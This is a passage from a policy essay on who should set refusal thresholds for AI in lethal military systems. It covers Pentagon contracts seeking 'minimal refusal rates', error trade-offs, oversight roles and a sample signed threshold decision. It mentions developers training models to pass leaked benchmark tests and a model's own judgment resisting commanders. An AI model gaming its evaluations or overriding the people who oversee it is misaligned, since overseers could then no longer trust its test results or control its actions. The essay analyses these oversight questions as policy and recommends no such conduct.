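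The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The outlet believes OpenAI's deal ultimately permits any use the government considers legal. The force of OpenAI's exclusions depends largely on who decides whether a use violates them. A section called "System Oversight" might specify who decides, but the government blacked it out completely. The absence of such a section from the documents released for Google and xAI proves little, because those documents don't include the companies' classified-network agreements.

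A contract version reported in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) comes much closer to setting a threshold. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The matching section is redacted in the version signed on 27 February, so the final terms are unknown, but by OpenAI's own account the Pentagon did ask for minimal refusal rates.

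A clause that limits only wrongful refusals is a poor specification, because it leaves obedience to unlawful orders uncapped. If a system has a d' of 2 (a measure of how well it distinguishes lawful from unlawful orders) and wrongly refuses at most 1% of lawful orders, it will obey at least 63% of unlawful ones. Cutting wrongful refusals to 0.1% raises that minimum to 86%. A better clause would cap both error rates on a test that the government runs itself.

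The contracts also allow developers to receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". The military should keep its matched orders out of those datasets, or developers could train their models to pass the test. Another clause lets OpenAI's engineers work at combatant commands, beside the officers most likely to want fewer refusals. Whoever signs the threshold should specify whether those engineers may change it.

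### The candidates

Elected leaders and the defence ministry have the strongest claim to set the threshold. They answer to voters for the war, and they can weigh a strike's effects on allies as well as on the people near the target. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered Anthropic's case. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote at the time that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. But some unlawful orders come from the top, and a minister who could secretly raise the threshold to 100% could disable the check on his own orders. The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons, since only the president can order a launch.

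Legislatures can guard against that by publicly setting rules that a minister can't quietly change. Tribe wanted lawmakers, not jurors, to weigh the two kinds of error in criminal trials, and the same argument applies here. But a single number in a statute would work badly, because the cost ratio in the earlier examples ran from 0.07 for an incoming missile to 1,000 for launch on warning, and discriminability can change with every new model. Legislators would do better to require a written decision for each type of mission, set outer limits and demand the test results.

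Commanders know the target, the terrain and the time available, and they already adjust how force is used through rules of engagement. But they see every refusal and few of the wrongful strikes, so they may raise the threshold too far. They could also lower it too far. If three levels of command each halved a 9% threshold to be safe, it would fall to about 1%, which treats carrying out an unlawful order as 87 times as bad as refusing a lawful one. The system in the example of 1,000 orders would then refuse about 233 lawful orders instead of 36. Commanders should therefore be able to adjust the threshold only within a range the ministry has approved.

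Military lawyers and weapons reviewers should decide which orders in a test are unlawful, and whether a proposed threshold allows more doubt than the law does. But the law doesn't supply a cost ratio, so a lawyer who picked one would be making a political and moral choice. Lawyers also depend on the leaders they advise, who can remove them, as Hegseth did when he dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Lawyers should be able to block a threshold that is too loose to be lawful, without choosing the ratio.

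The developer probably knows best how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. But nobody elected Anthropic, it can't see how the military uses Claude, and an army that changed suppliers would change its threshold too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies shouldn't make decisions about targeting or guardrails in war that are the state's responsibility. A reasonable division would let developers refuse to sell for particular uses and require them to disclose how their models err, while the state sets the ratio. Anthropic could keep its exclusions but would lose the customer, an outcome Amodei accepted when he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

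An international treaty could bind enemies as well, so an army wouldn't lose an advantage by being careful. But inspectors would struggle to verify a number inside software that its owner can change in minutes. Governments that disagree about how much doubt the law allows are also unlikely to agree on a ratio, though they might agree that each state must have a written threshold and someone who answers for it.

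A model's own trained judgment is still available when the radio is jammed, and it might resist a commander who is determined to break the law, as a conscientious soldier would. But training produces a threshold that nobody deliberately chose. This is a stronger objection than Holland Michel's, which is that the model takes a moral choice away from the commander. New releases and small changes in wording can move the threshold, and nobody can discipline a model for getting it wrong. That is another reason to keep the threshold in separate software. Testers should still count the times when the model refuses to estimate the risk, because the drone won't fire then either.

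### What present rules assign

Pentagon officials make the main decisions under Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 version, which the Pentagon is revising, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new review. The directive does not cover decision aids such as Maven.

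The 2023 directive doesn't mention refusing an unlawful order. Under its closest provision, a weapon must break off an attack or ask the operator for further input if it can't complete the attack in the time and area its commander and operator intended. This protects the commander's intentions from the machine's mistakes, but a weapon could comply fully while carrying out an unlawful attack that the commander intended.

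Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons but leaves each state to decide who conducts the reviews. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, though it conducts legal reviews under its own policy. The article doesn't mention refusal or specify whether changing the threshold of an approved weapon makes it a new one. A weapon with a changed threshold should be reviewed as new, because raising the threshold from 9% to 47% in the earlier example roughly doubled the number of unlawful orders the system obeyed.

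Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement covers how often these weapons refuse orders, or who decided when they should. The 2025 act's provision on human control of nuclear weapons doesn't mention refusal either.

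Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit these weapons' targets and the duration, location and scale of their operations. The group's conclusions covered permitted uses but didn't address whether a weapon should refuse an order or how much uncertainty should stop it. The group was later given the task of drafting elements of an international instrument for a review conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

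### A signed threshold decision

The missing rule could be a short document that the ministry must complete before a system enters service. This sample covers the drone sent against ammunition trucks, using illustrative numbers from the earlier examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Mission** | Strikes on ammunition trucks in one named district |
| **Cost ratio** | 10, because a mistaken strike would kill about 20 civilians and a missed truck would lead to about two deaths |
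| **Threshold** | With a link, ask a human between 2% and 80%; without one, refuse above 9% |
| **Evidence** | The software version, its results on 1,000 matched pairs of orders, and the estimated base rate |
| **Expected errors without a link** | Per 1,000 orders, 36 lawful ones refused and eight unlawful ones obeyed |
| **Changes in the field** | The commander may lower the 9% threshold to 5% but may not raise it |
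| **Default without contact** | Apply the threshold, but return nine minutes after the last clear view of the target |
| **Review date** | In six months, or sooner if the software, district or base rate changes |
| **Person responsible** | A named official in the defence ministry |

The nine minutes come from the earlier assumption about how often civilians arrive near the target. At that rate, the risk after nine minutes is 8.6%, just under the threshold. If the strike already carried a 2% risk when the drone last saw the target, the drone would have to turn back after seven minutes.

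The cost ratio of 10 treats all deaths alike. An official who thinks killing a civilian is twice as bad as failing to save someone would double the ratio to 20, which lowers the threshold to 4.8%. The system would then refuse 72 lawful orders and obey six unlawful ones. The document should record the estimated deaths separately from the moral weight, because intelligence staff can correct the estimate but the official has to defend the weight.

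One named official needs to sign the decision because responsibility spreads easily, as it did between military staff and Palantir after the Minab strike. Signing wouldn't make the official guilty of every unlawful strike, and commanders would still answer for their own orders. Any inquiry should judge the official on the evidence available at the time. Otherwise, the official, fearing one notorious strike, could set a threshold that stops hundreds of lawful ones.

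The exact threshold should usually stay secret, so that an enemy can't deliberately trigger refusals. The government can still publish the official's name, the review date and whether the system passed its test. Legislators on the defence committees and an inspector outside the chain of command should see the full document, including any objections from the lawyers and testers.
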